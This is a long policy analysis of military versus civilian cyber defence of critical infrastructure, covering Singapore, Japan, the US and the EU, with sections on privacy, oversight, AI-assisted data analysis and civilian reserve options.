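When Shanmugam announced in July 2025 that UNC3886 was attacking Singapore's infrastructure, he used Mandiant's name for the group, which Mandiant says has links to China. According to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international affairs, Shanmugam was asked about the link the next day, called it "speculative" and declined to discuss it. The Chinese embassy was nevertheless displeased.

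*What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats the announcement as the first time Singapore had called out a China-linked group. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident by Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Shanmugam told reporters that the government had publicised earlier attacks, though perhaps not the groups behind them. Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa think the careful wording signalled resolve while preserving diplomatic flexibility.

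The choice has practical benefits. Operators learned whose methods to look for, and Singapore avoided committing itself to a response or making a public accusation that it would have had to prove or defend. But whoever directs the group faced few consequences for the attack.

In a speech on 2 March 2026, Gerald Giam, an opposition member of parliament, asked the government to go further by working with other countries on clear red lines and declaring that planting malicious code in critical infrastructure is unacceptable (Giam, 2026, in *MDDI*). He also wants it to call out such attackers directly, while taking care about naming groups linked to states, and to threaten "calibrated counter-measures" that respect international law. A public declaration against planting code would help to fill the gap in the UN norm.

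The best evidence for the proposal comes from *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), which reports on a war game called Tantalus, run 394 times with 1,090 players. Players chose an action in secret, received any threats from the others, and could then change their minds, so the researchers could see when a threat had stopped an attack. This is almost impossible in real life. Threats worked about as well against planned cyber operations as against conventional attacks, but players made them far less often when they expected a cyber operation. Booth and Reddie conclude that states are neglecting a useful tool.

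The game supports Giam's position less than it seems to. Threats of cyber retaliation changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did, and Singapore has no nuclear weapons. The researchers caution that players may not behave like real policymakers. A small trading country would also face consequences from a failed threat that a player does not.

The law would also require Singapore to conclude that a particular government was responsible before taking countermeasures, which its ministers have declined to say. Singapore would not have to publish that conclusion. It could tell the suspected government privately what it has found and what it will do if the intrusions continue, which would deliver the threat without a public quarrel. Singapore may already have done this without the public knowing.

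## What happens to privacy and civilian control?

Soldiers who defend networks inside their own country can see a great deal about their fellow citizens, though they rarely threaten another state. An AI agent that only reads logs is unlikely to disrupt equipment such as a pump, but its access to the logs is the main risk for the people who appear in them. Civilians may also lose their say over what the armed forces do at home once soldiers work on these networks all year.

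### What a defender can see

A phone company's network reveals the most about people. Its traffic records show who contacted whom, when and through which mast, and therefore roughly where each customer was. The company can also read ordinary text messages, but not those sent through encrypted apps such as Signal. It also runs the systems police use to tap a suspect's line.

In a hospital, file names may include patients' names, and a copy of a computer's memory contains whatever record a nurse had open. A waterworks' control network holds almost nothing personal, but its office network has customers' addresses and bank details. Login records at any site show when and where staff work.

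Most defensive tasks need only a small part of this.

| Task | Data it needs | Data it can usually leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Find machines in contact with a known attacker | Traffic records: addresses, times and volumes | Calls, messages and files |
| Trace a stolen password | Login records for staff accounts | Staff email |
| Find the email that carried malicious software | Sender, subject and attachment of suspect emails | The rest of the mailbox |
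| Examine an infected computer | A full copy of its disk and memory | Databases on other machines |
| Work out what an intruder stole | Names and sizes of the copied files, and sometimes the files | Records the intruder never reached |
| Check a pump controller | Its program and settings | Customer accounts |

Privacy is hard to protect when investigators examine an infected computer, because they don't know in advance where a hidden program sits and so copy everything. A hunt that starts without any clue covers even more, and standing teams exist largely to carry out such hunts.

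A team can limit what it takes by searching the logs on the operator's own systems and copying only the lines that contain attackers' addresses. But the list of addresses may be classified, and the military may not want to load it onto a company's computer. The military then has a reason to copy the company's data to its own systems, which is worse for customers' privacy.

### Whose consent?

Nearly every arrangement relies on the operator's consent, without asking its customers. This matters little at a waterworks, which is a party to almost all the traffic on its network. A phone company mostly carries other people's conversations, so its consent is a weaker basis for monitoring. American wiretap law partly reflects this difference. The owner of a computer system can let officials intercept an intruder's communications, but only if they capture nobody else's.

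Asking millions of customers first would be impractical and would warn the intruder, but a government can tell them afterwards. Singapore did so, although it didn't say which customers' records the defenders had seen.

Privacy is an especially hard problem for Japan because Article 21 of its constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The new law addresses this by letting the government sign agreements with operators to receive traffic to and from their systems, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's guide, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). The government had designated 257 core operators by July 2025. Operators don't have to sign, but they need a good reason to refuse to discuss an agreement.

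Once the monitoring powers are in force, the government will also be able to collect cross-border and transit traffic without any agreement. Officials must have grounds to suspect a link to an attack and must show that other methods would be extremely difficult. Satoshi Inoue, a Communist member of parliament, called the lack of users' consent unacceptable, according to *Cyber defense bill becomes law, allowing gov't to collect information without consent* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, which comes from a news service close to his party. The power reaches well beyond Japan's residents because, according to the guide, almost all internet traffic across the Pacific changes cables in Japan.

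### Content, purpose and deletion

Japan's main protection is software that filters the collected traffic before any person sees it. The software keeps only "mechanical information" that appears related to the attack under investigation and immediately deletes the rest. This applies even to traffic that operators hand over by agreement. The government counts an email's subject, text and attachments as content, along with phone calls and the words and pictures on websites. It does not count addresses, times, data volumes or commands to machines as content. Email addresses are not content either, but officials must alter them so that they don't identify anyone.

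Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, promised in March that the government would analyse only "mechanical data" (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to begin active cyber defense operations in October* (2026)). KDDI Research's *Active Cyber Defence Legal Briefing* (2026), which a phone company's research arm wrote for the telecoms industry, is slightly less absolute, describing the exclusion of content as a rule "in principle".

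If traffic is deleted immediately, defenders who learn in March that a server belongs to an attacker can't search January's traffic for it. This matters because intruders can hide for a year. The operator could reduce the problem by keeping its own logs for longer, which would preserve the records without a government copy.

American rules allow much longer retention. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's manual on intelligence about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, lets its intelligence units keep information for five years if they targeted the person deliberately. They may keep it for up to 25 years if they collected it while targeting someone they reasonably believed to be abroad. After that they must delete it unless it meets the standard for permanent retention or a senior official extends the period. A 1980 directive covers the rest of the department and normally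 requires units to destroy information about unaffiliated civilians within 90 days. How long the military keeps a phone customer's data can therefore depend on which kind of unit collected it.

Limits on what the data may be used for look weaker than limits on what it may contain. Japan's law restricts whom officials may give the filtered data to, but its exceptions include the agencies that disable servers, and the government may share analysed information with foreign governments. The opposition member Shiokawa, who feared surveillance of civic groups, suggested that the police and armed forces could use the data for unrelated work. The minister, Masaaki Taira, replied that its use was "not necessarily limited to specific damage prevention" (Japan Press Weekly). The monitoring has not begun, and nothing suggests that such surveillance has happened, but Taira could easily have ruled it out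 and did not.

In the United States, a federal statute lets the defence secretary give civilian police any information that the forces collect in normal operations and that may be relevant to a crime. A hospital that invited a federal team to remove ransomware might not expect this. It has some reason to worry, because in June 2025 federal health officials gave immigration authorities personal data about people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for those on low incomes. The health officials had collected the data to pay for medical care. A good access agreement would forbid any use of the hospital's data except for defence, though a promise from a military team may not bind other parts of the government.

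### Soldiers, spies and police

One general, Joshua Rudd, leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, which share resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. This helps Cyber Command learn quickly what the NSA knows about a foreign group. But the officer whose teams help a power company defend its network also runs the country's largest electronic spy agency. Internal rules keep the two roles apart, but Rudd is responsible for both, and a company's lawyers largely have to trust that the rules are followed.

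The NSA began reorganising itself into five "mission centers" in September. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers,' including cyber and AI*, reports that it is unclear how this will affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command, or what will happen to the centre through which the NSA works with companies on security. Operators may therefore have to wait to learn where their data would go.

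Other countries mix these roles too. Japan's prime minister can ask the defence minister to help filter and analyse the collected traffic, and the government plans for police and soldiers to work in the same building. In May 2026 the Diet also voted to create a national intelligence council and agency. *Objecting to Legislation Establishing National Intelligence Agencies, Including the National Intelligence Bureau* (2026), a statement by the civil society group JCA-NET, treats government espionage and active cyber defence as closely linked and opposes both. Its argument is about where the laws might lead. In Singapore, the six agencies in Operation Cyber Guardian included the Internal Security Department, whose cases can lead to detention without trial. Britain mixes the roles without involving soldiers, because its civilian cyber agency is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

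Defenders need intelligence about attackers, so separating them completely from spy agencies would be a mistake. The information that defenders pass back to those agencies should be limited. A spy agency can tell a hunter which addresses to look for without receiving the customer records in which the hunter finds them.

### Who checks?

On paper, Japan has the strongest check. The Cyber Communications Oversight Commission has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. Each collection of traffic without an operator's agreement needs the commission's approval, and the commission then inspects how officials handle the data. It can recommend changes and demand disciplinary action. An official who misuses the data can go to prison for up to three years, or up to four for passing on a database.

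The commission, which also approves action against attackers' servers, must report to the Diet and publish a summary. The lower house added a list of figures the report must contain, including how many times soldiers, as distinct from police, asked to act against a server and how many times the commission agreed. The public may learn how often soldiers use the power, though probably not against whom.

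Critics have two serious objections. The police can enter a server without a court warrant, as Japan Press Weekly complains, so the commission has to do a judge's job. *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, also doubts how effective and independent the commission will be. Requiring consent from both houses makes it harder to fill the commission with loyalists, but a governing party with a majority in each could still do so. If the commission's first reports show that it approved every request, the counts alone won't show whether the applications were careful or the commission was weak.

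In Singapore, ministers are the main check. The government doesn't publish the list of critical systems. Janil Puthucheary told parliament in 2024 that he wouldn't give real examples even when members asked, because naming a system might expose it to attack (Puthucheary). The same secrecy covers newer categories, which could include universities. A company can appeal against its designation, but the appeal goes to the minister, and patients and phone customers have no part in it. Singapore's data protection law also exempts public agencies, which follow separate government rules.

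It is sensible to keep secret which server runs the trains, but hiding whether soldiers may search hospital networks, and under what rules, protects much less because everyone already knows that hospitals matter. Members of parliament can ask questions, but the governing party holds nearly nine in ten elected seats, so the answers seldom put ministers at political risk.

The US Congress has powerful committees, but they mainly see what the executive branch shows them. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. An inspector whom the president can remove is a weaker check on the president's orders.

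Estonia relies heavily on vetting its volunteers, which reduces the chance that a spy or criminal gets in but doesn't limit what an honest volunteer sees. Estonians can check online which officials have looked up their records in many state databases, a protection that few other countries offer. But a volunteer who copied a hospital server's disk would leave no entry in those access records, so the hospital would need its own record of what the volunteers copied.

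Courts can help only if someone can bring a case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone was monitoring them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is more open to such cases. In 2024 it found fault with a law that let the foreign intelligence service search cross-border traffic for cyber threats. The law didn't do enough to remove purely domestic communications, and the body that supervised the searches was too weak. The court gave parliament until the end of 2026 to fix the law. The ruling doesn't bind Japan, but it concerned the same kind of monitoring for the same purpose, and it shows that a court's decision to uphold such a law can depend on the quality of the filtering and supervision.

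### What AI lets a small team read

The shortage of analysts has unintentionally protected privacy. Suppose the 5,000 staff of a hospital group each receive 40 emails a day. If an analyst needs 30 seconds for each one, reading all 200,000 would take more than 220 people a full working day. A team of 15 could read about 7 percent, so it opens only the emails that trigger an alarm.

A language model removes that limit. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that Cyber Command's budget request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort rose from $5 million in fiscal year 2026 to $138 million in 2027. In the budget documents, the command says it needs AI to let operators "process large volumes of data" and respond faster. That is a good reason to want the tools, but they can also summarise every mailbox in a hospital.

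AI also weakens the distinction between content and traffic records that Japan's law depends on. In 2016 the Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell published a study of phone records from 823 volunteers. Without hearing any calls, they could infer that one volunteer had a heart-rhythm disorder because the volunteer had been in contact with a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and a hotline for a monitoring device. People did much of that work by hand, but a model could repeat it for every customer of a phone company. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also argues that pattern recognition weakens the distinction in Japan's rules.

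Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models for foreign surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Network defence has a narrower aim, but the same concern applies if the rules take effect only when a person opens a file. An AI agent could then read everything and show an analyst a summary that contains the private details.

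The simplest remedy is to treat reading by a model as reading by a person, with the same purpose limits and the same record of each search. The agent's log, which the operator needs in case the agent breaks something, would then also show what it read. Automation can protect privacy too. Japan's filter passes on only traffic that matches its criteria, so as long as officials keep those criteria narrow, customers have more privacy than if an analyst had read through the traffic.

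### When the help doesn't leave

Civilian control usually means that elected politicians command the armed forces, and all seven countries meet that test. But if soldiers do the threat hunting year after year, the civilian agency that nominally leads them may lose the staff who could judge the work or take it over, and so come to depend on the military.

American election security shows how this might start. Hegseth's election memo told military cyber and intelligence agencies to "mobilize every authorized asset, capability and partnership" but gave them no new powers (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon directs cyber, intelligence agencies to counter foreign election threats*). The military's share of the work can still grow when civilian offices shrink. The administration had dismantled or reorganised offices that tracked foreign influence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies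 to prioritize election defense*).

Sensors tend to stay in a network after the team that responded to a call-out has gone home. They keep collecting data until someone removes them, and no official has much reason to order their removal. Singapore's permanent teams and sensors have a sound purpose, since intruders may stay hidden for months, but neither the teams nor the sensors appear to have a public end date.

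Japan is already considering extending its monitoring from cross-border to domestic communications, before anyone can know how well the existing powers work. On 6 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to consider revising the laws, and members of the ruling parties argue that cross-border traffic alone provides too little information (*Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms*).

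The exclusion of domestic traffic was also part of the constitutional case for the law. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's expert saw no compelling basis for expecting violations and listed the exclusion among the law's protections. According to the government's guide, more than 99 percent of the attack traffic that police observed came from abroad. Supporters of monitoring domestic traffic can reply that attackers hijack machines inside Japan and send commands through them, which cross-border monitoring may miss. That is a fair technical point, but it needs evidence from actual operations. The law requires a review about three years after monitoring begins, so the Diet may expand it long before then.

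A better rule would make the military presence expire unless renewed. An agreement for sensors could last two years, and the operator, the civilian agency and a parliamentary committee would each have to approve an extension. They would need to see what the sensors had found and how often anyone had used the data for other purposes.

### Troops in American cities

Americans have recent reasons to distrust soldiers at home. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, President Trump took control of about 4,000 members of the California National Guard over the governor's objection and sent them to Los Angeles, along with some 700 Marines. In September a federal judge, Charles Breyer, ruled that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, but an appeals court put his order on hold. Breyer found that training material listed crowd control and traffic control as forbidden,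 yet commanders came to believe that a "constitutional exception" allowed both.

Courts also blocked deployments in Portland and Chicago. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the president use the Guard in Illinois while the case continued, because the government hadn't identified any legal authority for the military to enforce the law there. In Washington, D.C., where the president has more direct authority, Guard troops arrived in August 2025 to deal with what he called a crime emergency. The administration later extended their stay through 2026.

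Much of this doesn't carry over to network defence. The troops in Los Angeles stood in the streets with weapons and faced a hostile crowd. The cyber teams in St. Paul and Winona County came at the request of local officials, served under the governor and had no power over anyone. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2025 found that 58 percent of Americans thought the president should send armed troops only to face external threats, and hackers working for a foreign state are arguably such a threat.

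In January 2026, Trump threatened to use the Insurrection Act in Minnesota during protests against immigration enforcement. Three months later, the state's Winona County welcomed a National Guard cyber team. One county is weak evidence, but its officials evidently distinguished between soldiers under the governor and soldiers under the president.

Some of the disputes do carry over. The president can take control of specialists a governor sent, and the city's agreement with the first commander may not bind the new one. The Los Angeles case also shows that a list of forbidden tasks can shrink during a mission. Access agreements should therefore lapse when command changes, so the operator has to consent again.

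### Is a foreign spy worse?

Supporters of military help argue, with good reason, that an undefended network is not private either, because foreign spies can read it without filters, deletion dates or oversight commissions. Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies in an operation that became public in late 2024. It took the call records of more than a million people and obtained the calls or messages of a much smaller number, including people involved in that year's presidential campaigns.

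Letting defenders search private data can protect privacy when an intruder is present or likely and the defenders need less data than the intruder could take. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, refusing to let anyone search a phone network's traffic records would have protected the spies more than the customers. Who does the searching matters less, since the same argument applies to a civilian team.

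Large military stores of civilian data put privacy at risk because they are targets themselves. According to a Department of Homeland Security memo that became public in July 2025, the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon compromised one state's Army National Guard network for about nine months in 2024. It collected details of the network and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state. If that Guard unit had kept copies of infrastructure operators' logs, the hackers might have taken those too.

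A foreign service can blackmail an official or track an exile, but usually only the government of the country where people live can arrest them or stop their benefits. An exile from the spying country may reasonably fear the foreign service more, while an immigrant without papers may be more afraid of soldiers with access to a hospital's servers.

Privacy is almost never a good reason to keep military cyber units out of a waterworks, because pump settings reveal nothing about anyone. At a phone company, searching traffic records for known attackers is justified if the search is independently approved and the logs stay where they are. Reading messages would rarely be justified, because few searches for attackers require it.

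## Could a civilian reserve do the job instead?

A hired technician searching a hospital's servers raises fewer questions about command and constitutional law than a soldier doing the same work. Governments can keep private firms on contract for emergencies, organise civilian volunteers, pay for monitoring at small operators, or enlarge the civilian cyber agency. They can also require operators to improve their own defences, so that fewer need outside help. Each approach is already in use somewhere, but most have a short track record.

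### Private firms on contract

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a set of contracts with security companies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025. In *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, Poireault (2026) counts 47 private providers. Each had to pass a check on who ultimately controls it.

A hospital can't request help from these firms itself. Its country's cyber crisis authority or national response team sends the request, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, and ENISA assesses it. The incident must be significant or large-scale. The Act gives ENISA up to 48 hours to answer. That is far too slow to stop an intrusion that takes an afternoon, but the firms could still help with the recovery.

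Countries can convert unused incident-response services into preparation, such as exercises. This avoids paying for idle teams, but the days a firm spends on exercises in autumn are no longer available for an attack in December.

The European Commission is providing €36 million over three years. Assuming a specialist costs €1,500 a day, €12 million a year buys 8,000 days of work. A team of 15 working for ten days uses 150 of them, so the money would cover about 53 incidents a year, or about two for each member state. One coordinated campaign against several countries could use up a year's supply. The sum is still large for ENISA, whose 2025 budget was nearly €27 million, according to the security company Tripwire.

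The Reserve had its first test in June 2026, in an exercise with more than 5,000 participants that simulated attacks on rail and maritime transport (Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026)). Ukraine gained access to the Reserve the same month. ENISA doesn't appear to have published a count of real call-outs, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the firms arrive or how well they work. Many of the firms presumably also have private clients who would want the same specialists in a crisis.

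*EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the EU's auditors found governments and EU bodies share too little information, partly because national security laws restrict what they can share. More contracts wouldn't fix this. A country that doesn't know about similar attacks in neighbouring countries may not realise that it should ask for help. The auditors also found that, when they inspected, nobody was checking whether organisations that received EU cybersecurity funding were under foreign influence. The Reserve's ownership check deals with at least part of that problem for its own providers.

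### Volunteers under a civilian department

Michigan set up its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 under the state's technology department. At first the volunteers could act only after the governor declared an emergency, and the corps apparently went years without a call-out. A 2017 state law removed that condition. Under the law as passed, a local government, school, non-profit or business can ask the department for help, and the department can send volunteers for seven days, or longer if the department agrees.

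Under Michigan's law, volunteers can turn down any request. They are unpaid, though the state may cover their travel costs. They must pass a background check, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest, and they are immune from lawsuits unless they are grossly negligent. In 2013, volunteers in Estonia's better-known model had no comparable duty to protect business secrets.

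Michigan's volunteer corps had roughly 100 members in the late 2010s. Ten volunteers working for a week provide about 70 days of labour, which would cost €105,000 at the €1,500 a day assumed for the EU's contractors. The volunteers' employers bear part of the cost of this labour. The public record of call-outs and spending is too sparse to show what Michigan gets in return.

Ohio's Cyber Reserve also recruits civilians, but it is part of the state's militia, and its members, unlike Michigan's volunteers, answer to a military officer, the adjutant general. They receive pay when the governor activates them. They helped Cleveland after a ransomware attack closed its city hall in June 2024.

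### Free monitoring for small waterworks

The Water Watch Center, which opened on 7 August 2026, pays private firms to protect American water systems too small to hire security staff. It is a joint project of the National Rural Water Association, a trade group, and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts with roots in the DEF CON hacker conference. Five companies initially offered "managed detection and response", which means that they monitor a customer's computers remotely and act on alarms. Water Online's *Hunting Viruses In Your Water System* gives the eligibility limit as 10,000 customers, which covers 91 percent of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. (The total of 151,000 water plants also includes places such as schools and campsites with their own supply.)

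Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that the center was helping utilities in 26 states by late November. Even if all of the 100 or so systems that had contacted it already had monitoring, they would be only about 0.2 percent of those eligible. Three months is too short to judge whether the center prevents break-ins, and it doesn't appear to have published its costs.

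Unlike a Guard call-out, the center helps small utilities before an attack. But the attackers of July 2026 mostly used controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, which monitoring software for ordinary computers may not cover. For many utilities, the center's free advice may be more useful than the software, since an adviser can ask whether a modem is attached to the pump and who knows its password.

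Funding is the obvious weakness. DEF CON Franklin is seeking grants from philanthropists, and its founder said the federal government will have to step in eventually (Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). The government has begun a pilot in Texas in which private companies look for vulnerabilities in water systems and fix them at no cost to the utilities.

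### A larger civilian agency

Enlarging the civilian cyber agency is the most conventional option. Its staff already have legal powers and relationships with operators, and they work on incidents all year. CERT Polska's reconstruction of the attacks on Polish energy sites shows that a civilian team can do difficult forensic work on plant equipment.

The cost of rebuilding CISA's workforce is easier to estimate than the benefit. CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025, before cuts removed roughly a third of them. Replacing 1,100 people would cost $275 million a year, assuming $250,000 each including overheads. Only some of them would hunt for intruders, because CISA also publishes warnings, advises operators and protects federal networks. Rebuilding would take years even with the money, since experienced people who left for private companies may not want to return.

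In January 2026 the European Commission proposed strengthening ENISA's operational work and making it a hub for threat information. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), by EuRepoC, a European research group that tracks cyber incidents, questions the proposal's assumption that better operational structures can close the gaps in coordination. The auditors' findings support that doubt, because a larger ENISA would still depend on governments to share what they know.

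### Making operators protect themselves

Mandatory standards reduce the number of emergencies that either a military unit or a civilian reserve would have to handle. In July 2026 Singapore tightened its binding code for operators of critical services. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026) reports that operators must now use an intrusion-detection tool that CSIT developed. Some critical systems already had the tool, and the government plans to extend it to all eleven critical sectors. Every board member is now accountable for cybersecurity, whereas previously one knowledgeable director was enough. Boards must set out in writing how much risk they accept and how they would recover, and review this at least once a year.

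The code also covers the ordinary business systems around the critical ones. Operators have until the end of 2027 to obtain Singapore's highest security certificate for those systems, which requires them to be prepared in 22 areas. This target is sensible because intruders often enter through the office network and then move towards the equipment. A separate code for operators that use cloud services was due later in 2026.

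Singapore's rules are too recent to have results, and the government hasn't said what they will cost operators. The phone companies that UNC3886 attacked belonged to a sector that the Cybersecurity Act had covered since 2018, and the group still got in with a zero-day. Rules are more effective against neglect than against a patient, well-funded intruder. Singapore's rules also leave the armed forces some role, since the compulsory tool comes from a centre that answers to the defence minister.

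The EU's NIS2 directive applies the same idea to 11 highly critical sectors and seven others (European Commission, 2026). Countries must be able to fine the most important operators at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. Many countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. It also generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees, which would include many small waterworks.

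In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency lacks clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water systems. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, a 2026 opinion article in CyberScoop, reports that about 80 percent of those systems lack even basic protections. A bill by senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered standards and spend $600 million a year on water security. Spread evenly, each community water system would get $12,000 a year, which might pay for monitoring and some repairs but not for an employee. Without the money, a rule would probably just add paperwork at the smallest plants, where the same person fills in the forms and maintains the pumps.

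### Civilian and military help compared

The table compares four kinds of responders. The judgements are rough because no public study appears to have tested them against one another.

| | Contracted firms | Volunteers | Civilian agency | Military unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours with a local contract; up to two days for an answer from the EU Reserve | Depends on who can leave work | Hours, if staff are on call | Hours after approval, which may itself take days |
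| Skill | Frequent practice on real intrusions | Uneven, sometimes excellent | Sees patterns across many operators | Training against state-backed groups; often less experience with plant equipment |
| Legal simplicity | Mostly a matter of contract | Needs rules on liability and secrecy | Uses existing powers | Faces special limits at home in several countries |
| Trust | May want to sell the victim more services | May work for a competitor | May also be the victim's regulator | May share data with intelligence services |
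| Cost | High per day, low between incidents | Low for the state | Steady salaries | Low per call-out if the training is already paid for |
| Resilience in war | May withdraw or put other clients first | May have wartime posts | Likely to stay, but may lose staff to mobilisation | Can order people to stay, but needs them for military work |

St. Paul hired its contractor three days before the Guard arrived and did not need a governor's order. But a town without money or a contract might have waited longer for a firm than for the Guard.

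Cost is harder to compare because military help looks cheaper than it is. Contractors charge the full price of their work, but a governor who sends 15 Guard members pays for their days on duty, while the federal government has paid for most of their training. A state that uses them every month also takes time they owe to their employers and to military exercises.

The best argument against relying on contractors alone is that they may not be available in a war, though Ukraine's experience weakens it. Microsoft and other private companies helped defend Ukrainian networks after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, doing much of the work from abroad. But they chose to help, and they might choose differently in a war involving a country where they earn much of their income. A government can reduce this risk by hiring several firms under different owners and by checking how many of their staff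 it would call up.

### What still needs soldiers

Soldiers have a clear advantage at a site under fire. A contractor can refuse to send an engineer to a substation within range of artillery, and civilians shouldn't have to go. Remote work will often be enough, but somebody has to be on site to replace a ruined controller.

Attacks on an enemy's computers during an armed conflict should also be a military task, because civilians who carry them out lack a soldier's legal protections. The case for reserving such work for the military is weaker in peacetime, since Japan and Britain also involve civilians in it.

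The armed forces also have good reason to know the few civilian networks they depend on, such as the power supply to a naval base or the phone lines that carry orders. They need to plan for the loss of these networks and may have to restore them while other operators wait. That justifies joint exercises and perhaps a permanent team at those sites, but not at every waterworks.

It is less clear whether long hunts for state-backed intruders need soldiers, since civilians also led them in Singapore. A country with too few civilian hunters will need its military ones for now. Civilians can reset passwords, install sensors, restore backups and take controllers off the internet as well as soldiers can, provided that the government has paid for enough civilian responders before the attack.
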